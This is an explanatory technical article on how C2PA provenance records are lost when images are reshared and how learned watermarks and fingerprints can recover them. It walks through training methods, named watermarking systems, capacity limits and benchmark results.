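# Learned image watermarks and robust image retrieval for recovering provenance records

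## Why does an image lose its provenance record, and what can restore it?

A provenance record is a package of signed data that accompanies an image and describes its origin and later edits. Much of the work on such records follows the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard's term for the record is *manifest*; consumer products usually label it Content Credentials. A manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the image, such as the actions an editor performed on it or the earlier images that went into it. The claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature over the claim makes later tampering detectable. Software can also check whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

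An image's provenance record is normally stored inside the image file, but people usually pass on compressed, cropped or photographed copies, which usually lack the record. Two techniques can link such a copy back to its record. A watermark is a nearly invisible signal that software adds to the pixels before publication and that a matching decoder can read. A fingerprint is a code that software computes from the image without changing it, designed so that altered copies get similar codes. Both techniques depend on a registry, a database that stores the records with the identifiers or fingerprints used to look them up.

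### From the camera to the screenshot

When a photographer covers a flood for a newspaper, the photo's provenance record can begin in the phone. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced for Google that the Pixel 10's camera app adds Content Credentials to every photo it takes. Apple followed a year later with its own scheme. In an optional mode of the iPhone 18 Pro, the camera sensor signs the raw pixel data before they leave the hardware (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). The newspaper's picture desk then crops and brightens the photo. If the editing software supports C2PA, it writes a new manifest that lists the camera's version as a "parent" and signs the result. The file on the newspaper's website then carries a complete record from capture to publication.

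Then a reader shares the photograph on a social platform. The platform's servers send other users renditions, which are smaller or more heavily compressed copies made for different screens. Software that does not support manifests writes those copies without one. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post generated a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. The test used a single video, so it does not give a rate for photographs. Still, the eight platforms included services owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sat on C2PA's steering committee.

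Some platforms read the record on upload, even if they do not keep it. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 AI-generated images and videos and posted them to five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, with labels on 67% of the posts; Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* dates that audit to March 2026 and reports that Pinterest detected the C2PA data in OpenAI's files but missed it in Google's. A label provides much less information than a record. It tells viewers that a picture is synthetic, which does not help the flood photographer.

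In the flood example, a second reader takes a screenshot of the post and sends it to a chat group. The phone builds a new file from the colours on its display, so the screenshot would lack the manifest even if the platform had preserved it. Indicator found that even saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many services rely on. The record can be lost in these ways without anyone intending harm. An intact copy of the photograph's manifest may still be in a registry that the newspaper uses, but the chat group has no way to find it.

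### Why the file's own hash cannot find the record

Every C2PA manifest must include a cryptographic hash of the image, which could serve as a search key for a lost manifest only if the hashed bytes have not changed. A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). The same bytes always give the same string, and any change to them gives a string that looks unrelated. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

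Suppose one pixel of the flood photograph changes in brightness from 200 to 201 out of 255. No viewer could see the difference, but about half of the hash's 256 bits flip. When a verifier recomputes the hash, it no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the manifest doesn't validate for that file. C2PA calls this link between file and record the *hard binding*. If the hash covers the bytes of the file, even saving the same pixels again with different compression settings can break the binding.

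The link is deliberately strict, because a more forgiving one would let someone paste a different face into the photograph and keep the newspaper's signature. But as Collomosse and Parsons (2024) point out in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, this strictness makes the hash useless for lookup, because ordinary resharing changes it. A registry can't search for the nearest hash either, because the hash of a lightly compressed copy of the flood photograph is as far from the original's as the hash of an unrelated picture.

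### Two ways back

A *soft binding* is an identifier that lies in the content of an image, so it survives when the bytes change. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), a benchmark of openly available methods, summarises the rules in version 2.4 of the C2PA specification. A soft binding can be a fingerprint or an invisible watermark, but it must not replace a hard binding. It can locate a provenance record but cannot certify that the copy is unaltered.

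The newspaper adds a watermark before publication. It assigns the photograph an identifier, which is a string of bits, and software encodes this string, the watermark's *payload*, by slightly adjusting pixel values across the picture. The newspaper files the manifest in a registry under the same identifier and releases the marked image. Compression, resizing and the screenshot then weaken the pattern of adjustments. To find the manifest, someone in the chat group runs the decoder on the screenshot, reads the identifier and looks it up in the registry.

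A watermark can't hold the whole manifest, so the registry is still needed. Collomosse and Parsons put typical payloads at a few hundred bits, which is a few dozen characters of text. A longer payload makes the watermark either easier to see or easier to destroy.

To create a fingerprint, the newspaper's software computes a code from the picture's visible content and stores it in the registry beside the manifest, without changing the pixels. PDQ, a fingerprint that Meta released, is 256 bits long, the same length as a SHA-256 hash. Small changes to the picture flip few or none of PDQ's bits, but many of the hash's. When the person in the chat group computes the code from the screenshot, the result is close to the stored one but seldom identical. The registry therefore has to search for the nearest stored fingerprint, and it returns the manifest only if the distance is below a chosen threshold.

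A watermark has to be embedded before an image is released, so it can't help with photographs that are already online or with publishers that never ran the embedding software. It also alters the picture slightly, and some photographers will object to that. Lookup is simple, though, because the decoded bits identify one registry entry. A fingerprint leaves the image unchanged and works for existing archives, so a newspaper could register forty years of photographs. But at lookup the registry in effect compares the query with every image it holds, and each comparison can produce a wrong match.

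Collomosse and Parsons stress that a readable watermark also indicates that a record exists. An image with no watermark or metadata may have lost its manifest or never had one, and it is impossible to tell which from a fingerprint before searching for a match. A web browser that relied on fingerprints alone would have to query a registry about every such image on every page. This would create a heavy load and let the registry's operator learn a good deal about what people look at.

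Neither technique helps if no record was stored. In its description of the approach, *Durable Content Credentials*, the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry alliance that Adobe leads, gives the example of a photojournalist who puts privacy first and therefore keeps nothing about the pictures on any server. That photojournalist has to protect the file on its way from camera to publisher, because a lost manifest can't be recovered. C2PA somewhat eases this conflict between privacy and recovery, because the registry needs to hold only the manifest, not the image.

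### The three pillars

Collomosse and Parsons, who work on provenance at Adobe, argue for using signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints together, and call them the three pillars of provenance. They argue this because each has a weakness: anyone can strip metadata, an attacker can remove a watermark or copy it onto another picture, and fingerprint matching is inexact.

The order of operations matters in the combined scheme. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, software first embeds the watermark, then computes a fingerprint, writes both the identifier and the fingerprint into the manifest, and signs the manifest last, so the signature covers the fingerprint. To recover and check the record, the verifier decodes the watermark, fetches the manifest under that identifier, recomputes the fingerprint from its copy of the image, and compares it with the one in the manifest.

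The fingerprint comparison is meant to detect watermarks copied from one image to another. Suppose a propagandist copies the watermark from the flood photograph onto a fabricated picture of a collapsed dam. The decoder reads a valid identifier, and the registry returns the newspaper's genuine manifest. But the dam picture's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the manifest, so the check fails. Collomosse and Parsons note that the signed fingerprint would ideally be stored in the watermark itself, but a robust watermark has too little capacity to hold it.

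Fingerprint matching is much easier here than in a search because the copy is compared with only one candidate, which leaves one chance of a false match instead of the millions in a large registry. If no watermark is readable, the full search is still possible, and C2PA recommends that a person review the results. The three-pillar article is a design argument by people who build such a system, and it contains no measurement of how many stripped images the combination recovers.

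### What a match shows

If the lookup leads from the chat group's screenshot to the newspaper's manifest, the group learns that the newspaper signed an account of an image that looks like theirs. The hard binding still fails for the screenshot, so someone may have edited the picture after publication. The group would have to compare the screenshot with the original to find out.

A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that the record is true. C2PA states that its checks cover whether the record is well formed, untampered and from a trusted signer, but not whether its contents are correct. Signing at capture reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper leaves open whether the company's fraud analysis looks for this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) concludes that C2PA is promising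 but that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

The record is still useful against a very common kind of deception. Collomosse and Parsons cite reports from human rights organisations that most visual misinformation consists of unaltered pictures in a false context. If someone reposts the flood photograph three years later as evidence of a new disaster, a detector of manipulated images will not flag it, but a recovered manifest with the original date will show that the photograph is old.

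### How researchers measure these methods

For the visibility of a watermark, the usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between original and marked pixels. Higher is better. At 40 dB the typical difference is about 2.6 brightness levels, and at 50 dB about 0.8. Collomosse and Parsons report that creative professionals typically reject anything below 40 dB. PSNR is an average, though, and the eye is not: a regular pattern in a clear sky stands out far more than the same amount of change in gravel. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore also used FLIP, a measure that estimates what a person notices when flipping between two images. RivaGAN, one of the watermarks they tested, had a slightly higher PSNR than the older DWT-DCT method (40.5 dB against 39.3) but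 more than twice its FLIP error.

The basic measure of a watermark's survival is *bit accuracy*, the share of payload bits that the decoder reads correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is close to useless. A high score can also mislead, because a single wrong bit can point to a different registry entry or none. If errors were independent, a decoder with a bit accuracy of 0.99 would read a 100-bit payload without error only about 37% of the time. Researchers call the share of images whose whole payload is read correctly *exact recovery*.

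Fingerprints carry no payload to count, so they are measured by *recall@1*, the share of altered images for which the true original ranks first among everything in the registry. This measure covers only images whose original is in the registry. A search always returns a nearest entry, even when the image was never registered, so a service also needs to know its *false-match rate*.

The false-match rate can be measured per comparison or per lookup. The *pair-level* rate is the chance that a comparison between an unregistered image and one registry entry wrongly passes the threshold. The *query-level* rate is the chance that a whole lookup returns any wrong record. With N entries and an average pair-level rate p, looking up an unregistered image produces N · p false matches on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues set p at one in ten million for a registry of 98,985 images, which gives about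 one false match per hundred such lookups. If the registry grew to ten million similar images with the same threshold, the average would rise to one false match per lookup. A stricter threshold lowers this number but misses more true copies.

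## How are neural networks trained to hide and read a message in an image?

A learned watermark uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and a payload and makes small changes to the pixels. The decoder takes a possibly damaged copy of the marked image and outputs the payload's bits. Some papers call the two networks the embedder and the extractor. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Researchers train the two networks together on large collections of photographs, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. They stop when the decoder can recover random payloads from distorted images and the marked images still look like the originals. The newspaper in the flood example would run the finished encoder once on each photograph, with no further training.

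Engineers designed the patterns for earlier watermarks by hand. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) explains that a suitable mathematical transform can make such a watermark withstand rotation, scaling and shifting, but the watermark then loses its resistance to cropping. With training, an engineer can include both rotation and cropping among the distortions, and the networks usually learn a pattern that withstands both to some extent.

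### One training step

Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, set out the usual procedure before they change parts of it. Each step starts with an image x and a string m of random bits. The encoder computes a residual w, an array of the same size as the image that holds a positive or negative number for every colour value of every pixel. The software multiplies the residual by a strength factor α and adds it to the image:

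x_w = x + α · w, where w = Enc(x, m).

The encoder needs the image as well as the payload, so that it can put the larger changes where texture hides them.

The noise layer then distorts the marked image with a randomly chosen change, such as a crop, a rotation, a brightness shift or JPEG compression. This layer simulates what platforms and users will do to the image later, and is present only during training. The decoder turns the distorted image into a number between 0 and 1 for each bit of the payload, and any number above one half counts as a 1.

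The software computes the loss from these outputs, a single number that is high when the decoder gets bits wrong or when the watermark is too visible. It also computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each weight. This calculation runs backwards from the loss, through the decoder and the noise layer, to the encoder. The software then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Souček and colleagues trained Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, for 600,000 such steps with 256 images in each.

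The encoder can adapt to distortions only if the gradient passes through the noise layer. If blurring erases a fine-grained pattern, for example, the gradient pushes the encoder towards coarser patterns, which give a lower loss after the blur. If the noise layer blocked the gradient, only the decoder would improve, and it cannot recover a signal that the distortion has destroyed.

### The three terms of the loss

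Most designs add up three terms, each with its own weight λ:

L = λ_msg · L_msg + λ_perc · L_perc + λ_adv · L_adv.

The message term L_msg measures how far the decoder's outputs m̃ are from the true bits m. The standard choice is the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the n bits of the payload:

L_msg = −(1/n) · Σ [m_k · log m̃_k + (1 − m_k) · log(1 − m̃_k)].

If the true bit is 1, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11, an undecided 0.5 costs 0.69, and a confidently wrong 0.1 costs 2.30.

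The perceptual term L_perc measures the difference between the original and the marked image. It can be the mean squared error, from which PSNR is computed, or a measure such as LPIPS, which compares features that another neural network extracts from the two images. Souček and colleagues argue that these measures approximate human vision poorly. Mean squared error and PSNR don't account for where in the image a change occurs.

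The adversarial term L_adv comes from a third network, the discriminator D, which trains alongside the other two to tell original images from marked ones. Its own loss,

½ · [max(0, 1 − D(x)) + max(0, 1 + D(x_w))],

pushes its score above 1 for originals and below −1 for marked images. The encoder's adversarial term is −D(x_w), so the encoder lowers its loss by producing images that score like originals. Whatever artefact the discriminator has come to recognise, the encoder comes under pressure to remove.

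A residual of zero satisfies both the perceptual and adversarial terms perfectly, but it hides no message. If the weights on these terms are too high, training converges to a zero residual. When Souček and colleagues added mean squared error to their loss with a weight of 0.1, the results barely changed, but with a weight of 1.0 the decoder never did better than guessing. A more effective discriminator also reduces robustness, because training against it removes parts of the signal that the decoder relied on.

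Too much emphasis on the message term makes the mark easy to read but also easy to see. The first training phase of Watermark Anything, a design discussed below, has no visibility term and ends at a PSNR of about 25 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 brightness levels.

### Why JPEG blocks the gradient

JPEG compression is among the most common distortions that affect watermarks and one of the hardest to include in a noise layer. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 13 becomes 1.3, is rounded to 1, and is restored as 10 when software opens the file. A coefficient of 13.5 is also restored as 10. Small changes to a coefficient therefore have no effect on the output, except at the rounding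 thresholds, where the output jumps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, and backpropagation multiplies by that slope, so no gradient reaches the encoder.

One remedy is to replace JPEG during training with a differentiable approximation, as did HiDDeN, the 2018 system that established this way of training. A common approximation suppresses the high-frequency coefficients, which JPEG damages most. Another uses a separate neural network trained on pairs of images from before and after real compression. In both cases the encoder adapts to the approximation, and any difference from real JPEG shows up only after training.

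The straight-through method keeps the real compression and changes only the backward calculation. With T for the compression, the decoder receives

x̃ = x_w + nograd(T(x_w) − x_w),

where "nograd" marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two x_w terms cancel, so the decoder works on a genuinely compressed image. In the backward pass only the first x_w counts, so the encoder receives a gradient as though compression had changed nothing. That gradient is wrong in detail, but it comes from a decoder that has had to rely on features that survive JPEG, so it still pushes the encoder towards them. Souček and colleagues use this method for Pixel Seal. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ReliaGuard*, use it for a simpler rounding problem, the conversion of a marked image to 8-bit pixel values.

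MBRS, from 2021, is named after its "mini-batch of real and simulated" JPEG compression. For each small batch of images, training randomly applies real JPEG compression, a differentiable simulation of it, or no distortion. The real batches train the decoder on true compression artefacts, and the simulated ones give the encoder a gradient that reflects compression.

A more radical solution is to train in two stages. Researchers first train both networks without distortions, then freeze the encoder and train only the decoder on distorted images. The distortions can come from a video codec or any other software, because no gradient has to pass through them to the encoder. The MBRS paper objects that an encoder trained this way never adapts its pattern to the damage. Later systems, including Meta's Video Seal, use the method only as a second phase, after ordinary joint training. Experiments from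 2026, described at the end of this section, support the MBRS objection.

### From HiDDeN to RoSteALS

HiDDeN, by Jiren Zhu and colleagues, introduced the chain of encoder, noise layer and decoder that nearly all later designs share. StegaStamp extended it to photos that someone prints and then photographs again. The payloads in this early work were small, about 30 to 100 bits.

After MBRS addressed JPEG compression, RoSteALS (2023) added the watermark to a compressed version of the image instead of directly to its pixels. It uses a pretrained autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a small grid of numbers and rebuild the image from that grid. RoSteALS leaves the autoencoder unchanged and adds the payload to the grid, so the rebuilt image carries the watermark. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports that RoSteALS can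 hold more than 100 bits but that its watermark does not survive cropping.

### TrustMark: one network for any image size

These networks work at a fixed size, often 256 × 256 pixels, but a phone photograph may measure 4,000 × 3,000. Running an encoder on all twelve million pixels would be slow, and shrinking the photograph is out of the question. TrustMark, which Collomosse developed at Adobe with Tu Bui and Shruti Agarwal, scales the residual instead. The software makes a small copy of the photograph, computes the residual for that copy, enlarges the residual to the original size, and adds it to the untouched original:

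x_w = x + α · enlarge(w), where w = Enc(shrink(x), m).

The photograph stays sharp because only the residual is enlarged. The decoder shrinks each copy it receives to the same fixed size before reading it.

Souček and colleagues list three drawbacks. First, each value of the residual covers a patch of the full photograph (about 16 × 12 pixels in this example), so changes meant for a busy texture spill over its edge into smooth areas. Second, patterns that nobody would notice in a thumbnail can be obvious at full size. Third, training doesn't match use, because the decoder trains on small marked images that never went through the enlarging and shrinking. They also report that TrustMark leaves wave-like traces in flat areas, even though its designers used four losses to keep the mark invisible.

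TrustMark also includes a network that removes its watermark, as Kazempourradi and colleagues note, so that software can watermark the image again. In the flood example, the picture desk could use this network when the cropped photograph gets a new manifest and so needs a new identifier.

### Watermark Anything: a message at every pixel

Most decoders produce one answer for the whole image. If someone pastes a marked face into an unmarked scene, the rest of the image overwhelms the signal from the face. Sander and colleagues therefore treat watermark reading as segmentation, the task of assigning a label to each pixel. Their decoder outputs 33 numbers per pixel: one for whether the pixel carries a watermark, and 32 for the bits of the message there. To read a single message, the software averages each of the 32 message values over the pixels it classed as marked, then rounds each average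 to 0 or 1.

For each bit position, the encoder stores two short vectors, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. It looks up the 32 vectors for the payload's bits, averages them, and copies the result to every cell of a 32 × 32 grid, alongside a compressed description of the image. It then generates the residual from this grid. Because the whole message is present throughout the image, the decoder can recover it from any sufficiently large piece.

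To teach the decoder to locate marked pixels, training adds a distortion before the usual crops and compression. The noise layer draws a random mask (a rectangle, an irregular shape or the outline of an object) and restores the original pixels either inside or outside it. The loss has a detection part, which compares the predicted map with the true mask, and a decoding part, which counts bit errors only at pixels that are actually marked. Because some pixels are restored, the decoder also trains on unmarked pixels, which Sander and colleagues describe as a first among watermark decoders.

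The second phase makes the mark less visible. It multiplies the residual by a *just-noticeable-difference map*, which uses a fixed formula to estimate how large a change the eye would miss at each pixel. The values are high in textured areas and low in flat ones. Applying the map weakens the mark slightly, but further training compensates for this. PSNR rises to about 38 dB. In the same phase, the noise layer gives up to three regions of an image different messages. Without this training, the decoder mixes up the messages and reports the same wrong one everywhere. To separate the regions, the software groups pixels whose decoded bits agree.

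After this phase, the decoder could read five messages from five patches, each covering a tenth of the picture. It still worked after mirroring and a contrast change, but failed when JPEG compression was added. *Watermark Anything* embeds only 32 bits per message, and Sander and colleagues found it difficult to train with larger messages. They also acknowledge that repetitive patterns remain visible on some surfaces, such as animal fur. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) also uses a per-pixel map, but its decoder has a separate module for detection.

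### Pixel Seal: training against a discriminator alone

Pixel Seal carries 256 bits and drops the perceptual term altogether, so its loss consists of the message term with weight 1 and the adversarial term with weight 0.1. The designers control visibility by exaggerating the watermark for the discriminator. In place of x_w, the discriminator receives

x + β · (x_w − x).

The encoder has to suppress artefacts more thoroughly when β is above 1, because they are easier to spot, and it leaves more of them in the image when β is below 1.

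A loss of this kind easily collapses to the empty watermark, and a three-stage schedule prevents that. In the first stage only the message term counts and the strength α is 1.0, so the networks agree on a crude but readable pattern. The second stage switches on the discriminator and lowers α gradually to 0.2 along a cosine curve:

α(t) = α₁ + (α₀ − α₁) · cos(π/2 · φ),

where φ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of the stage. The last stage continues training at the final strength. When Souček and colleagues started with α at 0.2, or with the discriminator active from the beginning, bit accuracy stayed at 0.50 in both cases. They gave up on these runs after 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

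The discriminator checks only whether a picture looks natural, so a marked image could look fine and still differ a good deal from the original. This matters little for AI-generated pictures, where nobody has an original to compare, but it would matter to a photographer. Pixel Seal therefore also uses the just-noticeable-difference map, computed at the photograph's full size so that the enlarged residual does not extend into smooth areas. Training includes the same shrinking and enlarging as later use, and applies the discriminator and the distortions at high resolution.

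Tests on 100 photographs show what each part contributes. The team estimated visibility using a score based on Meta's internal user studies, where 1 means that 75% of viewers would notice the difference. The complete system scored 0.44, compared with 0.96 without the discriminator and 1.34 without the map. Training at a fixed 256 × 256 pixels hardly affected visibility but cut bit accuracy from 0.94 to 0.68 on images that had been cropped, compressed and darkened.

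The evidence for leaving out the perceptual term is weaker. With mean squared error at a weight of 0.1, the visibility score was 0.41, slightly better than without the term, and bit accuracy after the combined distortion was 0.91. The term therefore seems unnecessary but not harmful, and without it the designer doesn't have to tune its weight. One version of TrustMark was also less visible than Pixel Seal on Meta's test images (0.19 against 0.34), though it was much less robust.

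### Payload, invisibility and robustness

A watermark can change the picture only by a limited amount. The encoder must spread each bit over many pixels so that enough of them survive damage for the message to be read. A larger payload therefore leaves less signal for each bit. In Pixel Seal, raising β from 1 to 2.5 made the watermark less visible but also less robust. PSNR rose from 47.0 to 50.1 dB, while bit accuracy after the combined distortion fell from 0.94 to 0.86.

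To compare watermarks with different payloads, *Video Seal* (2024) uses a formula from information theory. If the decoder reads each of n bits correctly with probability p, the expected capacity is

C = n · (1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5 this is zero. A 64-bit watermark with a bit accuracy of 0.9 carries almost as many useful bits (about 34) as a 128-bit watermark with a bit accuracy of 0.8 (about 36).

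Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, asked how far current designs are from the limit on watermark capacity. They start from the fact that each payload needs a different marked image, so the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable images. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values of 8 bits each, so a watermark in it can hold at most 1,572,864 bits.

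A minimum PSNR reduces the number. If one treats each image as a point with N = 196,608 coordinates, a PSNR of at least τ means that the marked image lies within a sphere around the original with radius

ε = 255 · √N · 10^(−τ/20).

Counting the whole-number points inside the sphere then gives a capacity of roughly 600,000 bits for a uniformly grey image at 40 dB. Petrov and colleagues also built a simple code that comes close to the limit. At 42 dB, every colour value may shift by up to 2 levels in either direction, which gives five options per value, or 196,608 · log₂ 5 = 456,509 bits for the image. Images with very dark or very bright pixels lose at most one bit per colour value, because such pixels can shift in only one direction. Decoding without the original image removes only about 10,000 more bits in total.

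Making a watermark robust reduces its capacity much further, because a crop or a rotation can turn two different marked images into the same one. A heuristic estimate, based on how much each transformation shrinks the space of images, leaves almost 100,000 bits even under the harshest crop, but it may be too high. A second estimate is deliberately pessimistic.

| Colour image of 256 × 256 pixels | Bits |
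|---|---|
| Raw data, no constraint | 1,572,864 |
| Grey image, 42 dB, hand-built code | 456,509 |
| 42 dB and JPEG (linear version, quality 10), pessimistic estimate | 26,757 |
| 42 dB and rotation by 30°, pessimistic estimate | 14,676 |
| 42 dB and the harshest crop, pessimistic estimate | 904 |
| Payload of Pixel Seal | 256 |
| Payload of TrustMark | 100 |
| Payload of Watermark Anything | 32 |

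Petrov and colleagues conclude that capacity could be orders of magnitude higher than it is now. Even their pessimistic estimates support this for compression and rotation. For heavy cropping, the pessimistic estimate is less than four times Pixel Seal's payload, so the case for a gap that large depends on the heuristic. They also consider each transformation separately and measure visibility only by PSNR, whereas a real watermark has to satisfy every constraint at once.

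To check whether such complications explain the gap, the team retrained Video Seal without them, using a single grey image, no distortions and only a squared-error penalty. It managed 512 bits but not 1,024, where bit accuracy stopped at about 90%. An encoder and decoder of one linear layer each, about the simplest networks possible, hid 2,048 bits in the same image without error. Video Seal's network design therefore limits its capacity, at least in this easy setting.

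Chunky Seal, an enlarged version of Video Seal, carries 1,024 bits with a similar PSNR and an average bit accuracy of 99.2%, compared with 99.3% for the 256-bit original. Its encoder is about ninety times larger, with a billion weights, and is too slow for phones or large-scale use. The decoder reads 99.74% of bits correctly from an unaltered image. If errors were independent, it would recover all 1,024 bits only about 7% of the time, so some of those bits would have to be used for error correction.

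Gesny and Giboulot attribute the low capacity to design choices rather than model size. They found that current decoders in effect receive each bit as a plus or a minus over a separate noisy channel, which limits each channel to one bit, and that much of the decoder's internal representation is redundant. Their own system trains the networks to transmit an arbitrary direction in a high-dimensional space and penalises redundancy. With nearly the same network as Pixel Seal and the same PSNR of 48 dB, it reached about 2.5 times Pixel Seal's capacity. They calculated this theoretical capacity from bit accuracy, assuming ideal error correction, and did not decode complete messages of that length.

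Other work also suggests that images have unused capacity for watermarks. In *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found, to their surprise, that several open-source watermarks can share one image. In *Fast, Secure, and High-Capacity Image Watermarking with Autoencoded Text Vectors*, Evennou, Chappelier and Kijak (2025) attribute the low capacity of existing watermarks to the common practice of treating the payload as meaningless bits. With a much larger payload, an image could carry its whole provenance manifest and would no longer need a registry.

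### What limits robustness when the payload grows

In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) examined how robustness fails as the payload grows. They studied designs that divide the image into a grid of square blocks and write one bit into each. In a 256 × 256 pixel image, payloads of 64, 256, 1,024 and 16,384 bits give blocks 32, 16, 8 and 2 pixels wide. They trained the encoder and decoder only on undistorted images, then tested them on 1,000 photographs under 32 conditions. They measured the bit error rate, which is 1 minus the bit accuracy.

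The worst failures came from changes that shift the grid. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area altered the image equally in terms of PSNR (about 12 dB in both cases). The darkened image had an error rate of 0.0001, while the cropped one had 0.49, because the decoder was looking for each bit in the wrong place. Smaller blocks tolerate smaller shifts:

| Payload (bits) | Block width | No change | Rotation by 10° | Crop to 80% |
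|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 pixels | 0.0001 | 0.221 | 0.183 |
| 256 | 16 pixels | 0.0001 | 0.440 | 0.373 |
| 1,024 | 8 pixels | 0.0001 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| 16,384 | 2 pixels | 0.0006 | 0.500 | 0.499 |

To separate the effect of block size from that of payload, Bistroń and Piotrowski also wrote four bits into each 8-pixel block, as shades of grey. This quadrupled the payload on the same grid but raised the error under rotation only from 0.491 to 0.498. They take this as evidence that block size is decisive, but the error was already so close to chance that a larger payload could hardly have raised it.

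Training the decoder further on rotated and rescaled images, with the encoder frozen, barely helped. At a rotation of 5°, well within the training range, the error fell only from 0.021 to 0.018. This finding applies to designs that tie each bit to a location in the image. Watermark Anything instead copies the whole message to every cell of its grid, so its decoder can read the message without tracking each pixel's original position, but this limits its payload to 32 bits.

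Bistroń and Piotrowski also trained one decoder on real JPEG images and another on real H.264 video compression, again with the encoder frozen. Surprisingly, both became worse at the task they were trained for. The error rate rose from 0.29 to 0.40 at JPEG quality 75, and from 0.11 to 0.20 at a mild H.264 setting. A third decoder, trained on blur and colour changes, improved on blur from 0.016 to 0.0001, so the training procedure worked. The researchers' explanation is that the encoder had never adapted to compression, so the compressed image no longer contained the information the decoder needed. If so, robustness to compression has to come from training the encoder, which again requires a gradient through JPEG or a substitute for it.

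Video Seal, by contrast, reports that training the decoder alone on compressed video improved its accuracy. The encoder in that work had already been trained jointly with a noise layer, which may account for the difference. The frozen encoder in the 2026 experiments was trained without any distortion, and its error rate of 0.29 at JPEG quality 75 is far higher than that of systems trained with compression in the noise layer.

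Bistroń and Piotrowski also tested the usual remedy for a weak watermark, which is to raise its strength factor α. At 64 bits, multiplying the trained strength by 1.5 lowered the error at JPEG quality 75 from 0.29 to 0.25 but reduced image quality by 3.5 dB. Too much strength also causes errors, partly because pixel values are clipped at black or white. Of six settings between half and double the trained strength, three kept the error on undistorted 64-bit images below 0.001. At 16,384 bits, only the trained strength did, so a designer can't make a watermark of that size more robust after training by making it more visible. These measurements all come from one family of encoders at one image size.

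## Which ordinary changes does a learned watermark survive?

Most figures on a watermark's robustness come from the people who designed it. They choose the test images, the strength setting and the rival methods, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the same test on openly available methods. The team works for Original Pictures Technologies, a company that develops provenance software but none of the tested methods.

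The benchmark has two tracks. The fingerprint track, which later sections draw on, covers 35 methods. The watermark track covers 12 methods for images, audio and video. It tests image watermarks on 85 pictures: 24 small photographs from a Kodak collection, 53 larger ones from two research collections, and 8 panoramas.

The team hid a random payload in each picture and then applied 14 changes, one at a time. Six were compression settings (JPEG at quality 90, 75, 60 and 50, and the newer WebP format at 80 and 60). Two shrank the picture to three quarters or half of its width and height. Three cropped it around the centre, keeping 90%, 70% or 50% of each side. The last three were a slight blur, a 20% increase in brightness and a 20% decrease.

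To qualify for the ranking, a watermark needed a bit accuracy of at least 0.95 after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common default for shared pictures. It had to reach that accuracy both over all pictures and on the worst of the four collections. It also needed a licence that permits commercial use and evidence of a low false-match rate. Of 25 combinations of watermark and strength, 18 qualified.

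### Compression, scaling and brightness

All 18 also survived the other compression settings, the shrinking, the blur and the brightness changes. The table shows a selection, with the strength setting in brackets where a method has one. FLIP estimates visibility, so lower is better.

| Watermark | Payload (bits) | PSNR (dB) | FLIP error | Bit accuracy, JPEG 75 | Same, worst collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
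| Pixel Seal (0.15) | 256 | 48.3 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Video Seal (0.2) | 256 | 44.8 | 0.034 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| TrustMark-P (1) | 100 | 49.4 | 0.024 | 0.990 | 0.977 |
| TrustMark-Q (1) | 100 | 42.1 | 0.040 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Watermark Anything (1) | 32 | 45.3 | 0.043 | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| DWT-DCT-SVD | 64 | 39.1 | 0.051 | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| Chunky Seal (0.2) | 1,024 | 44.4 | 0.048 | 0.934 | 0.789 |
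| InvisMark | 100 | 50.1 | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.873 |
| DWT-DCT | 64 | 39.3 | 0.029 | 0.518 | 0.508 |

The methods in the last three rows failed the entry test. The classical methods, DWT-DCT and DWT-DCT-SVD, write the payload into frequency coefficients by a hand-designed rule. Decoding a DWT-DCT mark is close to guessing after ordinary JPEG compression. DWT-DCT-SVD passes, but its mark is more visible than the marks left by most learned methods.

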